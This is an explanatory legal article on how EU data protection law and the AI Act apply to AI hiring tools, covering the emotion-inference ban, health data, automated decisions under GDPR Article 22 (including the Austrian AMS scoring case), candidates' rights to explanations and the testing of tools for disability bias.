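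A tool that flags a candidate as having a speech disorder creates health data, for which the employer needs an Article 9 condition, even if the flag is only there so that the tool scores a stammer more leniently. The tool will also miss some people who stammer and flag others wrongly. The recording of a video interview doesn't itself fall under the ban on biometric data, which covers only data used to identify someone. Offering every candidate a choice of format before the interview avoids the need for a flag.

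### The ban on inferring emotions

Article 5(1)(f) of the AI Act prohibits the use of AI to infer emotions in the workplace and in education, except for medical or safety reasons. It also prohibits providers from marketing such systems for that purpose. The recitals give the weak scientific basis for these systems as a reason, because the way people express emotions varies across cultures and situations, and even in the same person over time.

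The Commission's February 2025 guidelines on prohibited AI practices expressly extend the ban to recruitment. The guidelines do not bind the courts, and an employer might argue that the ban doesn't protect a candidate because she is not yet in the workplace. But the Commission's reading makes sense, because a candidate is even less able than an employee to refuse an employer, and the Act's list of high-risk employment uses starts with recruitment.

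The ban is narrower than its wording might suggest. The Act defines an emotion recognition system as one that infers emotions or intentions from biometric data, such as a face, a voice or a way of typing, and the Commission also limits the ban to inferences from biometric data. Emotions, in the Act's sense, include excitement, embarrassment and contempt, but not physical states such as pain and fatigue. A system may also detect that someone is smiling, as long as it doesn't conclude that she is happy.

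| What the tool infers about a candidate | Data used | Is it covered by the emotion ban? |
|---|---|---|
| Excitement or embarrassment | Face or voice | Yes |
| Excitement | Wording of a typed answer | No |
| Fatigue or pain | Face or voice | No |
| Personality type | Tone of voice | Probably not, unless the tool infers emotions on the way |
| Disability | Face or voice | No |

The Act separately bans biometric systems that sort individuals by certain deduced traits, including race, religion and sexual orientation but not health or disability (Article 5(1)(g)). A tool that deduces from a candidate's voice that she has had a stroke therefore falls outside both prohibitions, although it will be high-risk once the rules for high-risk systems apply. For now the GDPR is the main obstacle, because the deduction is health data and an employer would hardly ever have an Article 9 condition for processing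 it.

A score for "enthusiasm" drawn from a candidate's voice is an inference about emotion, even if the vendor calls it energy or cultural fit. Tools that predict personality from tone, like those in the UK audits, are harder to classify. If the model first estimates how cheerful or tense the candidate sounds and then derives her personality from that, it uses a banned inference. Only the vendor's technical documentation will show whether it does this, so an employer should ask for it before buying.

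The Commission reads the exception for medical and safety reasons narrowly. It accepts therapeutic uses, such as a certified medical device that helps an autistic person, but not the monitoring of employees for burnout or depression. Safety means protecting life and health, not preventing theft or fraud, so a retailer that wants calm shop assistants cannot use the exception. An airline that wanted to detect fear in pilot candidates during a simulator exercise would have to show that the system protects passengers and that an instructor watching the exercise could not do the same.

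### Health details that nobody asked for

A candidate writes in her cover letter that she was treated for leukaemia in 2024. The application form didn't ask for this, and the employer would rather not know. The ranking tool still receives it with the rest of the letter, and the vendor may use it to train its next model.

The GDPR has no general exception for health data that the employer did not request. Sending a letter that contains such data is not explicit consent, and the employment-law condition applies only if the information is necessary for a particular duty or right. The Court of Justice softened the ban on processing sensitive data for search engines in *GC and Others* (Case C-136/17, 2019), which requires the operator to check sensitive pages only when the person concerned asks it to remove a link. A recruitment vendor has a weaker claim to the same treatment because it receives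 documents from identifiable applicants and can filter them before using them. The employer can help by telling applicants to leave out medical details and by having any they include removed before ranking or training.

In November 2025, as part of the Digital Omnibus on data protection, the European Commission proposed a new Article 9(2)(k) of the GDPR that would lift the ban on processing special-category data when developing and operating AI. The controller would have to take measures to avoid collecting such data and remove any that it found. If removal took disproportionate effort, the controller would have to keep the data out of the system's outputs and away from third parties. A new Article 88c would confirm legitimate interests as a lawful basis for developing and operating AI, according to ztfr.eu's *The Digital Omnibus and AI*. The package would also amend Article 22, on automated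 decisions.

In a joint opinion, the EDPB and EDPS (2026) welcomed the aim of an exception for "incidental and residual" sensitive data. According to the law firm Stevens & Bolton, they wanted improvements, including a clearer scope. They saw no need for the article on legitimate interests, because companies can already rely on that basis for AI in some cases.

The member states at first agreed with the regulators. In April, the Council of the EU's *Explanatory note accompanying the Presidency compromise text* (2026) limited the exception to controllers that don't intend to process sensitive data but end up processing some through their main activity. Cyprus, which then chaired the Council, also removed Article 88c. It argued that the GDPR should stay technology-neutral and that singling out one lawful basis could weaken controllers' responsibility to choose the right one. A revised Cypriot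 draft barred companies developing AI from using the exception for data collected through prompts, according to Agence Europe's *Cyprus Presidency of EU Council presents revised proposal on simplification of GDPR*. Under such a rule, if a recruiter pasted the letter into a company's chatbot, the company could not use the exception to train on the leukaemia sentence.

### The Council's position of 21 October 2026

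By October the Council had reversed its position on legitimate interests. Its new position, announced in *Digital rulebook* (Council of the EU, 2026), restores the article as Article 88bis.

| Text | Sensitive data in AI | Article on legitimate interests |
|---|---|---|
| Commission, November 2025 | Exception with duties to avoid, remove or shield the data | Yes, with an unconditional right to object |
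| Cypriot presidency, April 2026 | Exception only for incidental and residual data | No |
| Council, October 2026 | Exception only for incidental and residual data | Yes, with the GDPR's ordinary right to object |

The Council's text bars companies from deliberately collecting sensitive data and requires them to delete any they find, according to KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026). If deletion is technically impossible, they must keep the data out of outputs and away from third parties.

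The leukaemia sentence would probably qualify as incidental for a recruitment vendor, even though any vendor that handles thousands of applications knows that some will mention an illness. The case is weaker if the form has a box marked "Please explain any gaps in your employment", because that question invites medical answers. The exception would not cover answers in an accessibility box, which the employer collects on purpose, or a tool designed to deduce disabilities. It also would not protect an employer that rejects the candidate because of the leukaemia sentence.

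The article on legitimate interests has drawn the sharpest criticism. The Austrian privacy group noyb argues in *AI* that the article would make nearly any use of personal data for AI automatically lawful, and that the safeguards the Council added already apply. KIberblick, by contrast, considers that companies would still have to weigh their interests against those of the people affected. If noyb is right, a vendor could train on ordinary CV data with little justification. But even then, using health data in the CVs would still require an Article 9 condition, such as the new exception, because a legitimate interest provides only a lawful basis.

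In *The Digital Omnibus*, EDRi, a network of digital-rights groups, goes further than the regulators and wants the provisions on sensitive data deleted or, failing that, substantially strengthened. Among governments, Latvia told the Council of the EU that an exception for a single technology could fragment the law. Ströbele Romero (2026) reports in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* that Spain, Bulgaria and Estonia also objected to the rule on legitimate interests, while Poland, Czechia, Sweden and Denmark pressed for further changes to the GDPR.

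Supporters want clear permission for AI training. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) criticised the spring compromise text for moving reforms from the binding articles into recitals and guidance. The restored article addresses part of that complaint. Ireland, which chaired the Council in October, defends the whole package as simpler rules with high privacy standards, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026).

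*Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's position, although noyb counts Germany among the position's supporters. Germany wanted, among other things, a prior impact assessment and stronger protection for trade secrets, and it had proposed exempting some companies from the GDPR altogether, so its vote was hardly a defence of privacy.

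The European Parliament has not yet adopted a position. Its negotiators presented a first draft report on 13 July 2026 (Tar, 2026, *EU lawmakers' first draft sets stage for changes to Digital Omnibus package*). The draft would strengthen privacy protections and undo some of the Commission's relaxations, according to MLex's *Stronger privacy safeguards proposed for EU Digital Omnibus*. Other members responded with more than 1,500 amendments. The two lead negotiators disagree on the basic direction. Ströbele Romero quotes the social democrat Marina Kaljurand as refusing any compromise on data protection, and the conservative Aura Salla as calling for real deregulation.

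Trade unions have also criticised the package, Rudl notes. A European Trade Union Institute study of its possible effects concludes that the proposal weakens employees' data protection rights, according to netzpolitik.org (*Digitaler Omnibus*).

The Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027. White notes in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that negotiations with the Council can start only then, and they had not begun by early December 2026. A vendor that finds the leukaemia sentence in its training data this winter has to deal with it under the current Article 9.

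## The Austrian job-seeker score: automated decisions that count health against a person

Austria's public employment service, the AMS, built a statistical model to estimate each job seeker's chance of finding work. The model explicitly used health impairment as a yes-or-no input and gave people with an impairment a lower estimate. The AMS planned to use the scores when deciding which support to offer, such as training and counselling, rather than for hiring. But the main issue in the litigation over the model was when a score counts as an automated decision, a question that every employer with a ranking tool also faces.

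### How the model worked

The AMS began developing the model, known as AMAS, in 2016 and planned to make its advisers use it from 1 January 2021. Holl, Kernbeiß and Wagner-Pinter (2018), in *Das AMS-Arbeitsmarktchancen-Modell*, describe the method, a logistic regression fitted to cases from 2015 and 2016. The model adds up a number of points, z, for each person's characteristics and converts the total into a chance between 0 and 100%:

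chance = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

It assigned each person to a group based on a short-term and a long-term prediction. The table's information on planned support comes from PPC Land's *Austrian court rules employment algorithm complies with GDPR Article 22*.

| Group | Threshold | Planned support |
|---|---|---|
| High | Over 66% chance of at least 90 days' work within 7 months | Quick placement in a job |
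| Medium | Everyone else | Intensive support from the full range |
| Low | Under 25% chance of at least 180 days' work within 2 years | 90–95% of measures, but no expensive specialist training |

Holl and colleagues published the equation for the short-term employment chances of people who have just become unemployed. It starts from a reference person, an Austrian man under 30 with no more than compulsory schooling. He has worked in services for most of the past four years, has no earlier spell of unemployment and lives in a district with a good labour market. His z is 0.10, which gives a chance of 52%. Each difference from this profile raises or lowers z.

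| Characteristic | Points | A 50% chance becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Woman | −0.14 | 47% |
| Caring duties (counted only for women) | −0.15 | 46% |
| Completed apprenticeship | +0.28 | 57% |
| Health impairment | −0.67 | 34% |
| Aged 50 or over | −0.70 | 33% |
| Employed for less than 75% of the past four years | −0.74 | 32% |
| An earlier spell of unemployment of 180 days or more | −0.80 | 31% |
| Spells of unemployment in at least three of the past four years | +1.98 | 88% |

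The health entry subtracts 0.67 points, which roughly halves the estimated odds of finding work (the chance of finding it divided by the chance of not finding it), because it multiplies them by e^(−0.67), or about 0.51. For someone who would otherwise have a 50% chance, the odds fall from 1 to 0.51, and the chance falls to 0.51/1.51, or about 34%.

The AMS described people's past employment as the strongest input, and the table supports this. The large bonus for repeated unemployment probably reflects seasonal workers, who lose their jobs every year and find new ones. But past employment can also reflect an illness. If the reference man has a health impairment, his chance falls from 52% to 36%. If the illness also kept him out of work for more than a year, including one spell of unemployment longer than 180 days, his chance falls to 19%.

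A lower score could mean more support. A young Austrian man with an apprenticeship, a production job and one short earlier spell of unemployment has a 77% chance and is in the high group. With a health impairment, his chance falls to 63% and he moves to the medium group, which was to receive the most support. But recording an impairment could harm people near the lower threshold, who might lose access to specialist training. The published equation doesn't show how many people this would have affected, because the low group depended on the long-term prediction.

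Among newly unemployed people with a complete employment record, the prediction was right for 85% of those in the low group. The low group made up about 4% of the 440,000 cases, so the model was wrong about roughly 2,600 people in it, who went on to work for at least 180 days within two years. Holl and colleagues report separate figures for men and women, but none for people with health impairments.

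An employer who used the same equation to choose staff would almost certainly discriminate unlawfully against disabled applicants, because the equation would deduct 0.67 points from every applicant with an impairment, whether or not the impairment affected their ability to do the job. The employment equality directive also covers access to vocational guidance and training, so the AMS had to comply with it too, but the litigation concerned only data protection.

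### Where the model would fall under the AI Act

It is uncertain whether AMAS would count as an AI system under the AI Act. The European Commission's February 2025 guidelines on the definition of AI exclude some established methods, including logistic regression. Critics can reply that AMAS learned its coefficients from data and used them to make predictions about people, which is close to the Act's definition.

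If the Act did apply, the recruitment entry in its list of high-risk uses, point 4(a) of Annex III, would not be the best fit. The European Commission applies that entry to employment agencies whose software ranks job seekers for particular vacancies or suggests vacancies to them, but the AMS told the courts that its job placement was independent of the score.

Point 5(a) fits better. It covers systems that public authorities use to evaluate whether people are eligible for essential public assistance benefits and services, and the recitals mention services that protect people who have lost their jobs. But a specialist training course might not count as "essential". If either entry applied, AMAS could not qualify for any of the exemptions from high-risk status, because it profiled people.

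### The ban and the first reversal

In August 2020 the Austrian data protection authority prohibited the AMS from using the model as of 1 January 2021, unless it had a suitable legal basis by then. The statute governing the AMS listed the data it could process but did not mention profiling. The authority argued that a computed score adds new information about a person, so the statute had to provide for it expressly.

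The authority also considered the score a prohibited automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR. The AMS's internal guidelines left the final decision to its advisers, but nobody outside the organisation could enforce those guidelines. The authority feared that advisers with little time for each consultation would routinely adopt the score.

The Federal Administrative Court lifted the ban in December 2020. It found the statute sufficient and regarded the score as one source of information for the adviser, who made the decision. The authority appealed, and the supreme administrative court waited for the EU Court of Justice to rule on a German credit score.

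### *SCHUFA*: when a score counts as the decision

Article 22(1) of the GDPR gives a person the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The Court of Justice treats this as a prohibition, which applies even if the person never invokes it. Recital 71 gives online recruitment without any human intervention as an example of such a decision.

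In *SCHUFA Holding* (Case C-634/21, 2023), a bank refused a woman a loan after receiving a negative assessment from the credit agency SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA described its method in general terms but kept the weights secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

The Court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score almost always led to a refusal. The woman would have had no effective protection under SCHUFA's reading, because the agency would not have counted as making a decision and the bank could not have explained the score.

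The Court ruled on the assumption that the score was decisive and left the national court to establish the facts. The judgment therefore doesn't cover every score that a person looks at before deciding.

### The Austrian rulings after *SCHUFA*

Two weeks later, Austria's supreme administrative court annulled the decision that had lifted the ban (Verwaltungsgerichtshof, *Ro 2021/04/0010-11*, 2023). It rejected the data protection authority's argument about the statute, reasoning that a law that clearly describes a public task can be enough even if it doesn't mention the particular method of processing. The court also accepted that placing people in work is a substantial public interest, which met the Article 9 condition for processing health data. It noted that the AMS processed data only on impairments that limited the work a person could do, and that the statute prohibited disclosing health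 data to employers.

The Verwaltungsgerichtshof applied the same Article 22 test as in *SCHUFA*, even though the AMS both calculated and used the score, whereas in *SCHUFA* one company calculated it and another used it. An adviser's right to make the final decision did not take the score outside Article 22 if the score largely determined the person's group. The lower court had not established how advisers would actually use the score, so it had to hear the case again.

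On 1 September 2025 the Federal Administrative Court again ruled for the AMS. According to PPC Land, it found the advisers' involvement substantive for several reasons:

- An adviser always interviewed the job seeker before assessing her chances.
- Training covered factors missing from the model, such as motivation, debts and housing.
- Advisers could see an explanation of the classification and ask a specialist in their office to check it.
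- They could, and in some cases had to, depart from the computed value, and the software could not overwrite their correction.
- The AMS monitored the corrections so that it could intervene if an adviser accepted every score.

The data protection authority had cited expert reports that people tend to adopt an algorithm's recommendations. The court saw no sign that AMS advisers would do so despite the AMS's precautions. This is the weakest part of the ruling as a guide for employers, because the compulsory nationwide system never started and the court had to judge largely by the AMS's rules, training and planned controls. An employer that has used a ranking tool for two years has records of what its recruiters did, and a court can ask for them.

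Eurofound's *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025) notes that the court did not allow an ordinary appeal, though the authority could still attempt an extraordinary one. According to VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm*, the AMS will not revive the system despite its victory. It had already deleted everything connected with the model in autumn 2020, losing almost all of the roughly €2.5 million invested.

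Later that month, the data protection authority decided a case in which an energy supplier had automatically rejected a customer, without any human review, because of a score from the credit agency KSV1870. The authority held that the agency had made a prohibited automated decision by calculating and transmitting the score, as PPC Land's *Austrian authority rules credit scoring fully automated decisions unlawful* reports.

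### A recruiter who interviews the top 20 of 400

Suppose a recruiter receives 400 applications, has software rank them and invites the top 20 candidates to an interview without opening the other 380 applications. She chose how many people to invite, but the software determined who was rejected. EU data protection authorities count the loss of a job opportunity as a significant effect, so Article 22 applies to the 380 rejections.

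The 20 are in a different position if the recruiter interviews them and chooses based on the interviews, because she then makes those decisions herself. If she simply offers the job to the candidate with the highest score, the interviews are a formality and Article 22 applies again.

Reading the other applications helps only if the recruiter is able and willing to change the result. She could click through all 400 in 67 minutes, at ten seconds each, with the score beside every name. Spending three minutes on each would take 20 hours, but she could then notice that the person in 57th place lost points for a year of cancer treatment. The GDPR sets no minimum time, but a recruiter who has moved 30 people up or down the list and can explain why has much better evidence of a real review than one who has never changed a ranking.

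Checking a sample helps find errors in the tool, but it doesn't solve this problem. If the recruiter reads 50 of the 380 applications, the software alone still rejects the other 330.

The employer may leave the decision to the software only if one of three exceptions in Article 22(2) applies: the decision is necessary for a contract with the candidate, EU or national law authorises it, or the candidate has given explicit consent. Under the EU authorities' guidelines, automated shortlisting may be necessary for an employer that receives tens of thousands of applications, but a person can read 400. Consent is a weak basis in recruitment because candidates are hardly free to refuse.

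Article 22 also covers automated decisions that involve no profiling, such as an online form's rejection of everyone without a forklift licence. However, an employer that legally needs licensed drivers has a much better case for necessity.

Under the first and third exceptions, a rejected candidate can contest the decision, give her own view and demand that a person intervene. A law that authorises automated decisions must contain its own suitable safeguards.

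### How health data narrow the exceptions

Even when an exception permits a fully automated decision, Article 22(4) allows the decision to be based on special-category data under only two of the Article 9 conditions. Either the person has given explicit consent, or the processing is necessary for a substantial public interest under EU or national law. Both cases also require suitable safeguards.

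The employment-law condition, for example, allows an insurer to book an interpreter for a deaf candidate. Neither that condition nor the one for occupational medicine would allow the insurer's software to reject her because she asked for one. An employer with 40,000 applications might be able to justify automated shortlisting, but it would have to exclude health data from the process.

Removing one field does not remove all information about health, because cover letters and career gaps can also reflect an illness. Under the narrow reading of health data, a career gap is ordinary data, so Article 22(4) would not stop the software from marking an applicant down for it.

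The AMS had a substantial public interest, but the Verwaltungsgerichtshof found that the governing statute did not authorise automated decisions in the way Article 22(2) requires. It left the lower court to examine whether another legal basis existed. The lower court did not need one, because it found that the advisers made the decisions.

### What a rejected candidate can find out

Under Article 13 of the GDPR, an employer must tell candidates when they apply why it uses their data, its lawful basis for doing so, who receives the data and how long it keeps them. Article 14 sets similar duties for data from other sources, such as a recruitment agency. If the employer makes automated decisions covered by Article 22, it must disclose this in the notice and give meaningful information about the logic and the likely consequences. An employer whose software rejects 380 people does not meet that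 standard by writing "We may use technology to support recruitment". The EU's data protection authorities chose compliance with these notice duties as their joint enforcement topic for 2026.

A rejected candidate can use Article 15 to request a copy of her data, which she should normally receive within a month. The copy includes her score, even if a recruiter made the decision. If the decision was automated, Article 15(1)(h) also entitles her to an explanation of the logic behind it.

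The Court of Justice specified what that explanation must contain in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (Case C-203/22, 2025). A mobile phone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. The Court held that she was entitled to know the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, in a form she could understand. Giving her a complex formula would not be enough, but telling her how different data would have changed the result might help. If the company claims that the information is a trade secret, it must give that information to the authority or court, which then weighs the company's interests against hers. PPC Land's *Austrian court mandates greater transparency in automated credit decisions* reports that an Austrian court has since applied this standard to a credit agency.

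The AMS model's equation was public, and the AMS prepared answers for job seekers that listed the inputs, including health limitations. But few people could work out their own result from 23 numbers. A job seeker could use an explanation such as "Your chance is 36%, and without the health entry it would be 52%" to challenge the entry. A rejected applicant could similarly learn that she came 57th and would have come 18th without the gap in her CV.

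The Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026) ruled in June that the right to an explanation of the logic requires a concrete automated decision. A mail-order company had looked up a man's credit score in 2019, and the lower court found that a poor score could lead to an automatic refusal of certain payment methods. The lower court had not established that this happened to him, so the Verwaltungsgerichtshof annulled its decision. A job candidate's claim would fail for the same reason if the score was stored in a vendor's database but never used. A rejected candidate can point to a real decision, but she may still have to dispute how much the score affected it, usually without access to the employer's records.

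This gives employers an odd incentive to have a recruiter review every application properly, because Article 22 then does not apply and they no longer owe candidates an explanation of the system's logic under Article 15(1)(h). The AI Act partly fills that gap, since its duties also cover systems that only assist a human decision.

| Right or duty | What the candidate learns | Only for solely automated decisions? | In effect |
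|---|---|---|---|
| Article 13 or 14 GDPR | How the employer uses her data | No, except for the information on automated decisions | Now |
| Article 15 GDPR | Her data, including her score | No | Now |
| Article 15(1)(h) GDPR | How her data led to the result | Yes | Now |
| Article 26(11) AI Act | That the employer uses a high-risk system in decisions about her | No | From 2 December 2027 |
| Article 86 AI Act | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | No | Probably from 2 December 2027 |

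Article 86 gives a person the right to clear and meaningful explanations from the deployer of a high-risk system when a decision is based on the system's output. The decision must significantly affect her, and she must consider that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. The right applies only where other EU law does not already provide it.

Article 86 probably has no practical effect on recruitment before 2 December 2027. Unlike Article 26(11), it is not in the postponed part of the Act, so it has formally applied since 2 August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems listed in Annex III, and the rule that makes those systems high-risk does not apply until the December 2027 date. The list itself refers back to that rule, though a candidate could argue that being listed is enough. Like the Act's other rules for high-risk systems, Article 86 may never apply to an older tool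 whose design stays the same.

### Human review and human oversight

The AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them (Article 14). Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine. Deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority (Article 26(2)).

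| | Human review that takes a decision outside Article 22 GDPR | Human oversight under the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | The decision about one candidate | The system while it is in use |
| Person needed | Someone who considers the candidate's case and can change the result | Someone who can monitor, override and stop the system |
| If it is missing | The decision is prohibited unless an exception applies | The provider or deployer breaches its duties under the Act |

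An employer can comply with one requirement and not the other. If a trained manager watches the ranking tool's error reports and can switch it off, that may well be adequate oversight, but the software still rejects the 380 candidates without anyone considering their cases. Conversely, a recruiter who carefully reads all 400 applications makes the decisions herself, but she isn't competent to oversee the tool if she doesn't know that it gives unreliable scores to people who stammer.

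Of the AMS's precautions, the interview and the power to correct a score would have helped with the individual decision, and the training and the monitoring of corrections would have helped with the use of the system. An employer could copy most of these, but the interview is expensive. The AMS planned to speak to every job seeker it scored, whereas employers usually buy a ranking tool to avoid speaking to every applicant.

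### The proposed rewrite of Article 22

The Commission's November 2025 proposal to amend the GDPR would have turned the right in Article 22 into a list of cases in which automated decisions are allowed. It would also have changed the contract exception, so that an automated decision could be "necessary" even if a person could have made it. The recruiter with 400 applications would then not fail the necessity test merely because she had time to read them, but she would still have to show that the automated decision was necessary for entering into a contract. The restriction on health data in Article 22(4) would have stayed.

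In February 2026, the member states' first compromise text dropped the Commission's rewrite of Article 22, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft*. EDRi welcomed this because the Commission's version could have made automated decisions easier to justify. The deletion does not bind the Parliament or the final negotiations. For the separate article on legitimate interests, the Council restored in October what it had deleted in the spring.

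According to the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), Austria's data protection authority, the Commission also wanted to let organisations refuse an access request, or charge for it, if the person pursued aims other than data protection. This less prominent change could affect rejected candidates more directly, because a candidate who requests her score to prepare a discrimination claim could have fallen under the rule. The Council of the European Union's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), the same February draft, instead requires the organisation to demonstrate an abusive intention. One of its examples is a person who offers to withdraw the request in return for a benefit. A candidate could therefore still seek evidence for a claim, but her request could be treated as abusive if she offered to drop it in exchange for a payment.

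## Testing a hiring tool for disability bias

To find out whether a timed typing test shuts out people like the candidate with severe arthritis, an employer would have to compare disabled candidates' results with everyone else's. Its records don't show who is disabled, so it needs health data for the comparison, and processing that data requires an Article 9 condition.

A hiring tool can be biased against disabled applicants even if it never asks about disability. *Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems* (Van Bekkum, 2025) gives an example based on a real Dutch audit. A public body selects students for fraud checks by their type of education, their age and the distance to their parents' home. Together, these criteria may predict ethnicity, and the body can find out only by comparing them with data on the students' ethnicity. Career gaps and typing speed can be proxies for disability in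 the same way.

### Did the GDPR already allow such tests?

While the AI Act was still a proposal, van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius argued in *Using sensitive data to prevent AI discrimination* that the GDPR ruled out most tests of this kind. Applicants' consent would usually be invalid, they argued, and most other conditions required an EU or national law. They knew of no such law that authorised using sensitive data to correct AI systems.

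The employment-law condition is a doubtful basis for this testing. An employer could argue that it cannot obey the ban on disability discrimination without checking for it, but the employment equality directive prohibits discrimination without requiring anyone to compile statistics, so the data may not be "necessary" for a legal duty. The UK's Data Protection Act 2018 avoids this doubt by expressly allowing organisations to use health data to monitor equal treatment, with safeguards.

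Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius were less sure whether the EU should create an exception. An exception would let organisations test their systems and might increase people's trust in them. But stored data can leak, some companies might use testing as a pretext for collecting more data, and techniques for removing bias were immature. They report that they sometimes favoured an exception until one of them reconsidered overnight and told the other that the risks were too high. They left the decision to politicians, who chose an exception with strict safeguards.

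### From Article 10(5) to Article 4a

Under Article 10(5) of the AI Act of 2024, only providers of high-risk systems could use the exception, and only to look for bias in the data sets used to train, validate and test a system. Van Bekkum criticised both limits because a tool's effects also depend on how and where an employer uses it.

The European Union's Digital Omnibus on AI deleted Article 10(5) of the AI Act on 27 July 2026, six days before it was due to apply, and inserted a broader version as Article 4a.

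| Who wants to test | Article 10(5), deleted | Article 4a, in force |
|---|---|---|
| Provider of a high-risk system | Yes, its data sets | Yes, its data sets (paragraph 1) |
| Deployer of a high-risk system | No | Yes (paragraph 2) |
| Provider or deployer of any other AI system or model | No | Yes (paragraph 2) |

A retailer that uses a ranking tool can therefore now test it for disability bias, probably including its actual results as well as the data behind it. *Co-designing for Compliance* (He, Baranowska and colleagues, 2026) interpreted the Commission's proposal as still limited to data sets. But paragraph 2 of the final text doesn't mention data sets, and recital 9 says that bias can result from what deployers do.

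Paragraph 1 still refers to the provider's duty to examine its data sets, so the vendor that built the tool apparently may not measure how disabled applicants fare in practice, even though the retailer may. A vendor that wants to know has to ask its customers for totals.

Article 4a covers only AI, so an employer cannot rely on it to check for bias in its human recruiters or in a scoring formula too simple to count as AI.

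Paragraph 2 also states that it creates no obligation to test. If an employer chooses not to test, its ignorance of any bias is a poor defence, because indirect discrimination doesn't require intent. A rejected candidate may not need the employer's figures either. Binns and Kirkham note that under UK law claimants can use statistics to show indirect discrimination but don't have to.

Article 4a already applies. It belongs to Chapter I of the AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, and the amending regulation sets no later date for it. Recital 9 is less clear, saying that it should apply from the Act's "entry into application", but even if that means the general date of 2 August 2026, that date has passed. The recital adds that providers should be able to prepare for the high-risk rules, so a vendor need not wait until December 2027 to rely on Article 4a.

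A literal reading of Article 111(2), the exemption for older high-risk systems, would prevent employers with unchanged older tools from relying on Article 4a, although they have the most reason to test. A court would more likely conclude that Article 111(2) exempts those employers from the Act's duties without removing its permissions.

### Strict necessity and the six conditions

Both paragraphs allow only processing that is strictly necessary. Van Bekkum infers three requirements from the Court of Justice's case law. The organisation must define precisely which bias it is looking for and how. It must choose a less intrusive method if one works. It must also consider that the risk of a breach grows the longer it keeps the data.

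The retailer therefore needs a more precise purpose than "monitoring fairness", such as "comparing how often the tool shortlists disabled and other applicants for warehouse jobs in the spring round". This is precise enough to show which data the retailer needs. Each applicant has to say whether they are disabled, and perhaps give a broad type of disability, but not a diagnosis.

| Condition in Article 4a(1) | What the retailer could do |
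|---|---|
| (a) Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be effective | Test with invented CVs first and note what they cannot show |
| (b) Technical limits on reuse, and state-of-the-art security and privacy measures, including pseudonymisation | Store the answers under codes in a database that the recruitment software cannot read |
| (c) Strict, documented access controls and confidentiality duties | Give access to two named analysts and no recruiters |
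| (d) No transmission to, or access by, other parties | Keep the answers from the vendor |
| (e) Deletion once the bias is corrected or the retention period ends, whichever comes first | Set a deletion date before asking anyone |
| (f) Written reasons why the processing was strictly necessary and other data would not do | Add the reasons to its GDPR records of processing |

All six conditions apply under both paragraphs. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) turns them into a checklist for developers, which still uses the old numbering. Under condition (f), developers check whether they have clearly justified why anonymised or synthetic data could not achieve an equivalent result. Developers who have never tried such data will struggle to justify this.

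Condition (d) raises the hardest questions. The GDPR's definition of "third party" excludes processors, but Article 4a refers to "other parties", so it is unclear whether a cloud host or a hired statistician counts. In Ruohonen's clearer example of a breach, developers of a recruitment system share sensitive data with overseas bias researchers. Receiving data is easier to defend. Van Bekkum thinks a provider may obtain anonymised data from a body that collected them lawfully, such as a national statistics office. The retailer's safest course is to fetch the scores from the vendor, combine them with the disability answers on its own system, and send back only totals.

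Condition (e) suits a single test better than regular checks. If a vendor retrains its model every month, a bias it corrects in March may return in April, after the vendor has deleted the data. The vendor then has to ask a new group of people for their data. If the test finds no bias, there is nothing to correct, so the only deadline for deleting the data is the end of the retention period.

### What the data protection authorities asked for

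According to *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026), the Commission's November 2025 proposal kept the six conditions but lowered the threshold from "strictly necessary" to "necessary". The EDPB and EDPS responded in *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 1/2026*, adopted on 20 January 2026. They acknowledged that undetected bias can harm society as well as individuals, but insisted on narrow exceptions. Reed Smith's *EDPB EDPS issue joint opinion on the EU Digital Omnibus on AI* lists four requests about Article 4a.

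The legislature fully met the first, which was to restore strict necessity.

It partly met the second, which was to limit the exception to cases where the risk from bias is "sufficiently serious", in the words of the EDPS announcement. Paragraph 2 limits the exception to bias that is likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination, but it sets no threshold for how serious the risk must be. This makes little difference in recruitment, because bias against disabled candidates is likely to lead to unlawful discrimination.

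The authorities also wanted the recitals to give specific examples of systems outside the high-risk category that justify the exception. Recital 9 gives the example of tools that assess applications for public permits and licences.

Finally, they asked for confirmation that data protection authorities are primarily responsible for supervising this processing. Neither Article 4a nor recital 9 includes that confirmation. But the GDPR applies alongside Article 4a, so an authority can still act against an employer that misuses the data.

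### A lawful basis is still necessary

Recital 9 treats bias detection as a substantial public interest under Article 9(2)(g) of the GDPR. Article 4a therefore provides the Article 9 condition for processing health and disability data, but the processing still needs a lawful basis under Article 6.

Van Bekkum reached the same conclusion about Article 10(5) and thought legal obligation was the most plausible basis, because Article 10(2) requires providers to examine their data sets for bias. The vendor of a new recruitment tool can rely on that basis only from 2 December 2027, when the duty starts to apply. The retailer will have no such duty even then, because paragraph 2 says it creates none.

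Both can instead rely on legitimate interests, which include protecting people from discrimination. They must tell applicants about the test and let them object. Van Bekkum points out that if too many people object, those who remain may no longer be representative. A public employer can rely on its public task if national law provides a sufficient basis.

### Why disability is harder to measure than sex or age

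Employers often know applicants' sex and age, neither of which is special-category data. To test for disability bias, however, they must first decide whom to count as disabled. An applicant may have official disability status, meet the directive's definition without that status, or need an adjustment for a broken wrist that will heal. If the only question on a form is "Are you disabled?", applicants must each choose their own definition.

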